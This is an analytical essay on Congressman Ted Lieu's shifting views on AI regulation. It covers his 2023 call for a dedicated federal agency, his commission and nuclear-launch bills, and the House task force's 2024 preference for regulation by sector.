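# Ted Lieu on regulating AI: from a dedicated federal agency to regulation by sector

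## Lieu's 2023 case for a dedicated AI agency

Ted Lieu is a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles County and one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree. His parents brought him from Taiwan to the United States when he was three. He studied computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown, then served as an Air Force lawyer (Selvin, *Congressman Ted Lieu*, 2023). He served on the Torrance City Council and in the California legislature before entering Congress in 2015. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, 2026 (Daily Bruin, *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair*, 2026). He takes up the post in January 2027, when his party takes control of the House (KSL, *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority*, 2026).

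In January 2023, Lieu called for a dedicated AI agency, a new federal body that would make and enforce rules for AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. In December 2024, a House task force he led with the Republican Jay Obernolte instead recommended regulation by sector, which leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee each field, such as medicine, finance or road safety. Lieu may have changed his mind, agreed to a compromise, or moved to a third position. Telling which requires knowing what he proposed in 2023, which was more tentative than the phrase "dedicated agency" suggests.

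### Statutes, rules and preemption

Congress makes law by passing statutes, which need a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. It often leaves the technical detail to a federal agency by giving it the power to write rules. These rules can carry the force of law, and agencies must follow set procedures in making them (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026). LSU Law's *Notice-and-Comment Rule Making* uses food safety as an example. A statute may direct the FDA to prevent the sale of food packed in insanitary conditions. The FDA must then decide what "insanitary" means, perhaps down to the number of insect parts it will allow in a pound of butter, and it must publish its proposal and take public comments before the rule becomes final.

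Both of Lieu's answers rely on this division of labor but differ over which agency should write the rules. Under regulation by sector, the FDA would regulate software that reads X-rays, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal safety standards for cars, would regulate software that steers them. A dedicated AI agency would write rules for AI across fields, or for whichever kinds of AI Congress assigned to it.

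States also pass AI laws, but a federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), this power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and Congress can use it explicitly or by implication. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may adopt stricter water standards than the federal ones. A recent example of a ceiling is a draft bill of June 2026 that would override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, according to a news story republished by Lieu's office as *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

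### The op-ed of January 2023

The New York Times published Lieu's op-ed *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) on January 23, 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The op-ed's first paragraph warns of autonomous weapons in the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. Lieu then told his readers that ChatGPT had produced that paragraph in a few seconds. His prompt began, "Write an attention grabbing first paragraph of an Op-Ed on why artificial intelligence ..." Lieu wrote the rest himself. Three days later he introduced a short House resolution in favor of Congress focusing on AI. ChatGPT had written the whole text, as his office announced in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

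Lieu described himself as both "enthralled" by AI and "freaked out" by it. Some of the harms he listed were disruptive, such as AI-written essays that teachers cannot tell from a student's own. Others could be deadly, and his example was a Tesla whose "full self-driving" feature apparently malfunctioned in a San Francisco tunnel at Thanksgiving 2022. The car stopped suddenly and the resulting crash injured nine people, though Lieu noted that the exact cause remained uncertain. He also wrote about discrimination, noting that the facial recognition systems police use are less accurate for people with darker skin.

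Lieu's argument for an agency starts with facial recognition because he had already tried to legislate on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Act of 2022* (2022), which he introduced that September, would have required police to get a court order before running a face through a database. To get one, they would have to show probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony. The bill made exceptions for emergencies, missing children and a few other cases. Police could not use the technology to track people through video footage, and a match alone could not justify an arrest. If police broke these limits to identify someone, that person could sue for at least $50,000 per violation. States and cities could keep stricter laws.

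Lieu and his staff spent more than two years working on the facial recognition bill with privacy and technology experts, and he correctly expected that finding the votes would take even longer. The sponsors introduced a second version in 2023, according to the Office of Rep. Marc Veasey's *Reps. Veasey, Lieu, Jackson Lee, Clarke, Gomez, and Ivey Introduce Bill* (2023), and a third in July 2025. The third was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*.

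The bill also would not have covered a use of facial recognition that Lieu complained about in the op-ed. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, had used the technology to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its owner, but the bill applied only to law enforcement. Two years of drafting had produced a bill for one group of users of one kind of AI, and Lieu concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each use.

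Lieu therefore called for a dedicated agency. He wrote that an agency is nimbler than the legislative process, employs experts, and can reverse its mistakes. He conceded that creating one would be a huge undertaking because AI is complicated and poorly understood. But he noted that the same is true of how molecules interact with millions of different human bodies, and Congress still created the FDA to regulate drugs. Lieu used the comparison only to show that incomplete knowledge need not rule out regulation. He did not propose that AI companies should need approval before release, as drug makers do.

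Lieu did not ask Congress to create the agency at once. He wrote that going from almost no regulation to an entire agency "would not pass Congress", so the work had to proceed in steps. The first step would be a nonpartisan commission to recommend how to structure the agency, which types of AI to regulate, and what standards should apply. He gave only a rough guide to which AI needs regulation, writing that the AI in a smart toaster may need none, while the AI in a car that can go over 100 miles per hour does need it. He praised the draft risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, but pointed out that it was voluntary. A January 24 news report, which Lieu's office republished, gave the same order, with a bill for the commission first and then one for the agency.

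### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu introduced the commission bill on June 20, 2023, with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Buck had also joined Lieu's bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, promised a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023).

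The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) proposes a 20-member commission with ten members from each party. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber would appoint three members each. The president would appoint the other eight, but would have to choose four from lists that the opposing party's leaders in Congress drew up. Every member would need a background in computer science or AI, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, and members with any one background could not form a majority.

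The commissioners would have had three main tasks. They would review how federal agencies currently divide the oversight of AI among themselves, whether those agencies have the capacity for it, and whether their approaches agree. They would recommend any new government structures. And they would develop a binding approach based on risk, sorting applications into those with unacceptable, high or limited, and minimal risks. The timetable was tight by the standards of Congress:

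| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 45 days after enactment |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment |
| Interim report, with any urgent proposals | 6 months after all members are in place |
| Final report, with a full regulatory framework | 6 months after the interim report |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report |
| End of the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report |

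Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Lieu introduced it, the final report could have arrived as late as August 2024, and creating an agency would still have required a separate law. The bill stated that Congress could still legislate on AI in the meantime. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who supported the commission, told Selvin that it was already "so late in the game" and worried that the panel would be too beholden to industry.

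The bill would not have created an AI agency, and it left open whether one was needed. The commission proposed in the op-ed was to recommend how to structure an agency, while the one in the bill was to recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed". It could have fulfilled that mandate by finding existing regulators sufficient. The bill did presuppose binding regulation of some kind, since the commission's final report had to contain recommendations for a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework".

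Supporters could therefore expect different things from the bill. In statements Lieu's office collected for the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called a centralized authority over advanced AI "a critical step". Public Citizen, a consumer group, spoke of "a potential new agency". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, welcomed the bill because it put understanding the technology before considering regulation. Buck also wanted Congress to hear from experts before the government acted.

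Lieu's own descriptions of his proposal had softened well before June. On February 1, nine days after the op-ed, he said at a public event that the commission would advise Congress on "how we should regulate artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In early June he told a reporter that "we need to get more regulators in our federal agencies" who understand the risks of AI, according to FedScoop's *Bill to create bipartisan commission on regulating AI expected later this month*. That remark fits regulation by sector at least as well as it fits a new body. By February 2024, his office's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* described the op-ed as his vision for a commission and did not mention the agency he had called for.

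There are two plausible explanations, and they may both be true. The bill needed Republican sponsors, so it could hardly promise a new regulator. Lieu may also have left the question to experts because he believed what he said at the launch, that members of Congress should be humble about how much they did not know. Either way, his public commitment to a dedicated agency was weakening a year and a half before the task force reported.

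The bill had ten cosponsors, five from each party. The House referred it to its science committee on the day it was introduced, and neither LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* nor the American Institute of Physics bill tracker's page of the same title lists any later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### How well the argument holds

Lieu's premise about Congress is hard to dispute, since the history of his facial recognition bill and the wider record both support it. Laperruque (2022), an advocate at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote in *The Facial Recognition Act* that members of both parties agreed on the need to restrict the technology, but that Congress had enacted nothing while a dozen states had passed rules.

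Congress's slowness is a reason to delegate decisions to an agency, but not necessarily a new one. Existing regulators also employ experts, move faster than Congress and can revise their rules. Under Lieu's own bill on facial recognition, Congress would have set the limits and left the technical work to existing agencies. NIST would have tested the systems' accuracy every year, and the Justice Department would have decided by rule how accurate a system must be before police may use it. The promised flexibility is also limited, because any agency, old or new, has to publish its proposals and hear comments, and generally has to do so again to repeal a rule.

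The FDA comparison has a similar problem, because the FDA regulates a sector. It oversees drugs, medical devices and most food, but not molecules in general. Pesticides, for instance, fall largely to the Environmental Protection Agency. Taken literally, the precedent favors having people who know medicine regulate medical AI. Lieu used the comparison only to show that Congress can build a capable regulator for a subject that scientists only partly understand, and it does show that, but it doesn't support a single agency for a technique used in every industry.

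His main example, self-driving cars, is weaker still. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can already set safety standards for these cars and order recalls of defective ones. If it handles driving software badly, the obvious remedy is to give it more engineers or clearer powers. A separate AI agency would leave one regulator responsible for the brakes and another for the software that applies them. A defender of the agency could fairly answer that AI experts are scarce and that the government should gather them in one place rather than have every regulator compete for them. But a central team that advises the existing regulators might solve that staffing problem just as well.

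A much better reply is that ChatGPT belongs to no sector. The program that wrote Lieu's opening paragraph could also answer a medical question, draft a fraudulent email or write computer code. A sector regulator typically deals with such a model only once somebody uses it in that regulator's field. By then the developer has decided how to train it and how thoroughly to test it, and those decisions affect its behavior in every field. Several regulators could find the same flaw without any having clear authority over its source. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most industries, comes closest to filling this gap, but its job is consumer protection and competition, and it does not test models before release.

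Lieu did not make this case in the op-ed. The closest he came in 2023 was a clause in the commission bill directing the commissioners to study the feasibility of a structure to oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose". The argument also supports a narrower agency than the op-ed suggested, one that would oversee the most capable general models and their developers but not necessarily Teslas or police cameras.

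Lieu drew a similar line that September. At a Washington Post event covered by MeriTalk, he compared most AI to a large ocean that lawmakers could ignore, and the AI that might need rules to a small lake. He put three kinds of AI in the second group: AI that could destroy the world, AI that could kill individuals, and AI that harms society, for example through discrimination in hiring. He wanted "more AI trained regulators" for planes, trains and automobiles, people who understood how AI works in each sector. He called the harms to society "much harder to figure out" and named no regulator for AI that could destroy the world.

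## The 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

On April 26, 2023, three months after dismissing separate laws for each use of AI as impractical in the op-ed, Lieu proposed a law for a single use. He introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) with Ken Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) on May 1, joined by Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Under the bill, Congress itself would forbid one use of AI, without creating an agency or asking a regulator to write rules. The ban would apply to the government rather than companies.

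### What the bill forbids

The bill would impose its ban by restricting spending. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress appropriates, and Congress can attach conditions. The bill would bar the government, in any fiscal year, from spending federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control.

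The ban's scope depends on two definitions. The sponsors took one from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They wrote their own definition of meaningful human control, which requires people to control the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of the weapon's use. The bill uses the directive's definition as it stands on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not narrow the ban later by rewriting its policy.

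The bill does not cover an AI system that detects what looks like a missile attack, warns the president and ranks five possible responses, leaving the president to pick one and officers to carry it out. Such a system cannot attack anything by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapons system. This would be true even if the president had only minutes to decide and simply took the top option.

The bill would forbid a system that detects the same attack, selects a target and launches a missile without anyone's approval, since no person controls the target, the timing or the launch. It would also forbid a system that waits for the president to authorize retaliation and then chooses the targets itself, because a human decision to use nuclear weapons isn't enough to satisfy the definition. The bill wouldn't affect an ordinary ballistic missile, which flies to a target that people chose before launch.

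The bill has some gaps. It restricts money spent "to use" such a system, so read literally, it would let the Pentagon research and build one. It has no penalties or inspection scheme. A broader statement that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon appears only as a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion without legal force. The bill also does not change the president's power to order a launch.

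### A law for an existing policy

The most common objection was that the military already had this rule. The Verge described the bill as an attempt to make "extra-double-sure" of a ban already in Pentagon policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, had committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

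The sponsors agreed that the policy existed and quoted the review in their press release, which the Massachusetts news site Framingham Source republished. They said they wanted to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy". One administration can drop another's posture review without asking Congress, but a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. The sponsors also cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel Congress set up in 2018. It had recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

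Events in 2026 made the sponsors' worry look more reasonable. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes three of them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

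None of this was a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons. But if vendors must accept any lawful use, their contracts no longer add limits beyond the law's, so what the law forbids matters much more, and so far it forbids little. ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, told the armed services committees in June that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control.

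The bill was also stricter than the directive it borrowed from. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this does not mean manual control. A commander can assess a situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Lieu's definition would also require a person to control which targets a nuclear weapon struck and when. The posture review might rule out autonomous nuclear weapons too, but "in the loop" is a less precise phrase, and a future Pentagon could interpret it broadly.

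### AI that advises the president

The second objection is harder to answer. The posture review covers actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that execute it. The bill leaves out actions that inform the decision, so in this respect it is narrower than the policy it was supposed to protect. An AI system could lead a president to launch by raising a false alarm or leaving the most cautious response off a list of options, without anyone breaking the law.

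Advisers on AI at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Fox News in April 2023 that they wanted AI to assess data faster and give commanders options, while humans kept the final say. Kasperowicz, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, cited this as evidence that the military was already following the principle behind the bill. But the advisers were talking about tactical decisions, where a commander may have some chance to check the AI's work. A president facing a possible nuclear attack may have almost no chance to do so, and human control could then amount to approving whatever the AI recommends.

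A defender of the bill can reply that launching is easier to define than advising. Early warning has relied on computers for decades, and a carelessly written ban on software that informs the president could cover the programs that process radar signals. Better software might also recognize a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. These are good reasons not to ban AI advice, but they don't justify leaving it unregulated.

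Two Senate texts from 2026 would regulate some of this advice instead of banning it. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, covers weapon systems in which AI prioritizes or recommends targets or courses of action. The Pentagon would have to name a commander who is accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. It would also have to keep records of the system's decision logic and design the system so that operators analyze its output. The bill might not cover stand-alone warning software, since it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft from the office of Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, is broader. It counts any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", as well as AI that supports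 urgent military decisions.

Rules like these need people to test systems, read the records and update the standards. A ban needs much less of that work, so Congress could write Lieu's in a few lines. To regulate AI advice, lawmakers have to rely on an expert body again, and in both texts that body is the Pentagon, which would be regulating itself.

### What Congress did next

The bill attracted 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors in the House, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker's page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Neither that page nor the tracker's page on the Senate version lists any action after introduction. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, marks the bill as defunct in its entry *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

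They also tried to attach the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes one every year, so it often carries measures that would stall on their own. Lieu offered a House amendment in 2023 that Kasperowicz reported had bipartisan support, and Markey filed one in the Senate, according to Fox News. The ban did not become law this way either.

In December 2024, the same month as the task force's report, Congress enacted a milder provision that does not prohibit anything or cut off any money. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Like Lieu's bill, it covers carrying out a decision but leaves out the posture review's reference to informing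 one. In the same section, Congress endorsed the careful use of AI to make early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

The posture review had set a policy on AI in nuclear command two years before section 1638, so Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* goes too far in presenting the section as the first such American policy. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the section. Congress then stated the principle in a statute, which a president cannot withdraw alone.

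The next year's act did not go further on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of its nuclear provisions, *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, includes none on AI. The act did require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, as Basumallik and colleagues note. Earlier acts had required briefings on changes to the directive and annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress required the Pentagon to report on its policy but let it decide what the policy would be.

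Proposals for an outright ban returned in 2026. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed barring the Pentagon from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted a defense act for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the idea to the 2023 bill. The wording came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

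The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Lieu's bill had partly covered targeting by barring autonomous weapons from selecting targets for a launch without human control. However, the committee's ban applies whether or not the AI is part of an autonomous weapons system, which makes it harder to evade by defining a weapon narrowly.

The draft may not pass in this form. BillTrack50 records that the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill on July 23. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate's was still the committee draft. The House Armed Services Committee had taken a lighter approach in its text, directing the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The two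 chambers must agree on one text before any ban can become law.

### Agreements with China

The national security commission had wanted China to make the same commitment, and China did so in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats this as the same policy that Congress was about to enact in section 1638. The two are similar, but the American text concerns carrying out a president's decision, while the Lima statement concerns the decision itself. The Lima statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify either country's compliance.

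Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Bessent does not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action.

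This is wider than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war, but it may require less human control. An officer who approves a target chosen by a machine is "involved" in the decision, but that would not meet the definition in Lieu's bill unless the officer really controlled the choice of target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The report in AsiaOne relies on Bessent's description and quotes no agreed text.

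### Legislating one use at a time

Lieu's bill is about the easiest possible case for a law on a single use of AI. The act it prohibits is easy to describe, and almost everyone agrees that the harm would be extreme. The only user is the federal government, whose spending Congress already controls, and the military said it did not want to do what the bill prohibited. The facial recognition bill had none of these advantages.

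Even so, Congress had not enacted the ban more than three years later. The delay supports Lieu's claim in the op-ed more than it undermines it. Congress can try to regulate a single use of AI when it is this dangerous and this easy to define, and the 2026 Senate draft suggests that it may eventually succeed. Few other uses are nearly as dangerous or as easy to define. For example, thousands of employers use software to screen job applicants, and Congress would have to define unfair screening before it could forbid it.

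## The task force's case for regulation by sector

In September 2024, Axios asked Lieu whether Congress needed new laws against bias in hiring software or only had to enforce existing ones. Lieu described both options without choosing. The government could "simply fit AI into that body of law", meaning existing employment law, or it could forbid companies to deploy a system until it passed certain checks. He said it "remains to be seen" which approach the states and the federal government would take (Axios, 2024). Three months later, the task force he led with Jay Obernolte mainly favored relying on existing law.

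### How the task force worked

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created the task force on February 20, 2024, and each appointed 12 members. According to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the members were to explore how America could keep leading the world in AI "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". They came from 20 committees, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), so many of the committees that would have to write AI laws were represented. The member list in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) includes Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored Lieu's commission bill, and Don Beyer, who had sponsored his nuclear bill. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez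 on the left to conservative Republicans such as Michael Cloud of Texas.

Obernolte, the chairman, is a former video game developer with a graduate degree in AI. At a conference in September 2023, he said that Congress still had to work out whether to use a dedicated agency or a "sectoral approach", according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*.

The task force met 25 times in 2024, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*. It consulted more than 100 experts, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and civil rights advocates gave their views during the drafting. The report was published on December 17, 2024, and has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, though *Unpacking the Final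 Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) counts 85 recommendations.

Lieu (2025) later called the report unanimous in the Los Angeles Times, and NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* also reported that every member had backed it. The members reached agreement partly by naming no bills. Axios reported from the launch that they had disagreed over wording and that trying to endorse particular bills had become counterproductive. They left out the Algorithmic Accountability Act, task force member Yvette Clarke's proposal that companies report to the Federal Trade Commission on bias in their systems, and even the AI Grand Challenges Act, which Lieu and Obernolte had sponsored together. Members could therefore sign the report without agreeing on what any law should say.

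### The argument for existing regulators

The task force first asks whether a problem is new because of AI. If a bank turns people down for loans because of their race, it breaks the same law whether an employee or a program made the decision. In such a case, Congress may only need to make sure that the bank's regulator can detect the discrimination. The task force accepts that other risks are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist", in a passage of its report quoted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

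Some problems are partly new. Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the task force and a doctor, told the Ripon Society that a medical algorithm could be "totally different" a year after its approval, because the software keeps changing. He also asked whether an algorithm that a health system had tested on patients in San Francisco would work the same in a small rural hospital in Alabama. The FDA already regulates medical devices, but a single approval is a poor way to check a product that changes every few months. People who know medicine are probably the right ones to improve that process.

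Obernolte's main argument for leaving AI to existing regulators is that its risks are "highly contextual". At the same event, he said that something unacceptably risky in a medical device might be "completely benign" in a video game, and that sector regulators understand the difference.

Suppose two companies use the same image recognition technique. One builds a device that looks for tumors in scans, and the other builds a game in which computer-controlled enemies look for the player. Each system misses one target in fifty. In the hospital, that means missed cancers, and a regulator would want to know which patients the device fails and whether a doctor also reads the scan. In the game, it means the player sometimes gets away, which may make the game more fun. Separate rules for each use avoid the problem with a single accuracy standard, which would either force the game studio to pay for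 clinical testing or let the device maker sell something dangerous.

This is a strong argument against uniform rules, but a dedicated agency could write different rules for different uses. Lieu's op-ed had distinguished the smart toaster from the fast car, and his commission bill would have sorted AI by risk. The European Union's AI Act, whose approach Obernolte called wrong, treats the AI in many medical devices as high-risk and puts almost no duties on the AI in video games. The stronger argument for the existing regulators is their expertise. Regulating medical AI requires judging how harmful a missed tumor is and what testing would catch such an error, and a new agency would have to hire people with that expertise away from the FDA or do without it.

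The example also assumes that each company builds its own system. If both used the same general-purpose model, no sector regulator would oversee the model's developer.

Existing regulators can do this work only if they understand AI, so the task force wanted to give them shared help. According to Kudrin and colleagues, it recommended that NIST keep giving agencies technical support and that the government find new ways to hire AI experts. It also recommended that Congress support both research into evaluating AI systems and common standards for doing so, and that sector regulators get the resources and knowledge to deal with AI in their own fields. This would pool scarce expertise without creating a new regulator, which largely answers the staffing argument for a dedicated agency.

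The task force's case leaves open whether regulators would have enough money. A regulator with legal power over AI but nobody who can test it will often have to rely on what the company says. At the launch, Obernolte said that regulators needed tools and resources but that many departments "have the resources that they need already". That same week, Congress was preparing a stopgap spending bill that would keep key technology agencies underfunded, according to Axios. Two months later, Lieu told an Axios (2025) event that if Congress funded the AI Safety Institute, the federal team then responsible for testing advanced models, the executive branch would have to carry out the institute's work, but that the matter was part of a larger budget fight.

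Finally, the task force argued that Congress should legislate in steps. Obernolte said it would be foolish to think that lawmakers knew enough to pass "one big bill next month", and that the task force had divided the job into "bite-sized pieces", according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Lieu had also wanted to go step by step in 2023, but he wanted a commission and then an agency that would write the detailed rules, whereas the task force's approach relies on more acts of Congress.

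That is a serious problem, because Lieu had argued for an agency because Congress could not pass a separate law for every use of AI. The task force would reply that regulators can handle most uses under existing laws, so Congress only has to fill the gaps. But its own members gave reasons to doubt that Congress would do so. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, complained at the launch that his proposal on visas for science students kept failing despite "overwhelming bipartisan support", partly because of disputes over which committee was in charge. Obernolte told the Ripon Society that nearly every policy committee would have to act for the recommendations to succeed. He wanted the House to turn the task force into a select committee, a special committee for one subject, to get them started.

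### What the report leaves open

The report supports "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", a phrase quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. According to Route Fifty's paraphrase, Obernolte and other members contrasted this with universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes at the launch press conference. Under a licensing regime, developers would need the government's permission before building or releasing certain models. Kudrin and colleagues go through all 15 chapters and mention no recommendation for a new agency or for licenses. But a preference for existing regulators doesn't rule out a new one for problems they cannot address, and the members made their remarks at a press conference, not in the text they all signed.

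None of the 15 chapters is specifically about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This is the largest gap in the argument, because these models are the hardest to assign to a sector. The task force acknowledged that its report is "not the final word on AI" and that members did not fully explore many important issues. Lieu wrote in 2025 that they had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or running code, because such agents "weren’t really a thing yet". An agent that books a medical appointment, pays for it and emails an employer is acting in areas overseen by several different regulators.

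The chapter on open and closed systems discusses developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The task force found that this helps research and competition but also helps criminals and foreign adversaries. It did not conclude that the government should restrict open models, but it did not rule out restricting them later. Waiting is risky because a developer can't take back weights that other people have already copied. Sector regulators can then only deal with each misuse as it appears.

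On national security, Kudrin and colleagues report that the task force recommended congressional oversight and more AI training at the Pentagon, and that it believed the military must be able to use AI anywhere in the world, including in contested areas. Their summary mentions no ban on autonomous weapons. Lieu's nuclear bill had drawn support from both parties, and Congress enacted its milder policy the same month, so the task force could have gone further on this subject.

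The task force devoted a chapter to preemption but put off deciding whether Congress should override state AI laws. It set out several ways to do so, including a federal floor, a federal ceiling and a temporary ban on state action. It acknowledged that states can tailor their laws and experiment. It recommended that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that apply to AI in different sectors.

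### Supporters and critics

Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected fifteen responses in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, praised the report for spelling out what to regulate, who should do it and how. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, liked its focus on "demonstrable harms over speculative risks". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, said the findings closely matched its own call for a sector-specific approach based on risk.

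Castro is right that the report is clear about who should regulate, but it is much less clear about how. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote that the report described many harms of AI and offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address them. The recommendations that Axios picked out support that criticism. They include having Congress "explore" transparency for people affected by AI decisions and "examine" export controls. The task force's 24 members had very different politics. They agreed on where to look, but a more specific report would have lost some of them, which explains why the recommendations are weak.

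Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, criticized Chilson's focus on demonstrable harms as "ex-post", meaning that the government acts after people have been hurt. She wanted basic guardrails, transparency requirements and safer design early in development, and she compared waiting on AI to Congress's delay on social media.

Her description doesn't fit every sector. The FDA reviews many medical devices before anyone can sell them, so regulation by sector can be strict in advance if the sector's own law requires it. But this protection depends on which sector a product falls into. In 2024, no federal regulator reviewed a general-purpose chatbot before children could use it. Chilson could reply that rules against imagined harms may block useful products and still miss the harms that actually occur. That is a fair objection to detailed design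 rules, but it is less persuasive against requiring a developer to test a product and publish the results, since people would need testing to find out which harms are real.

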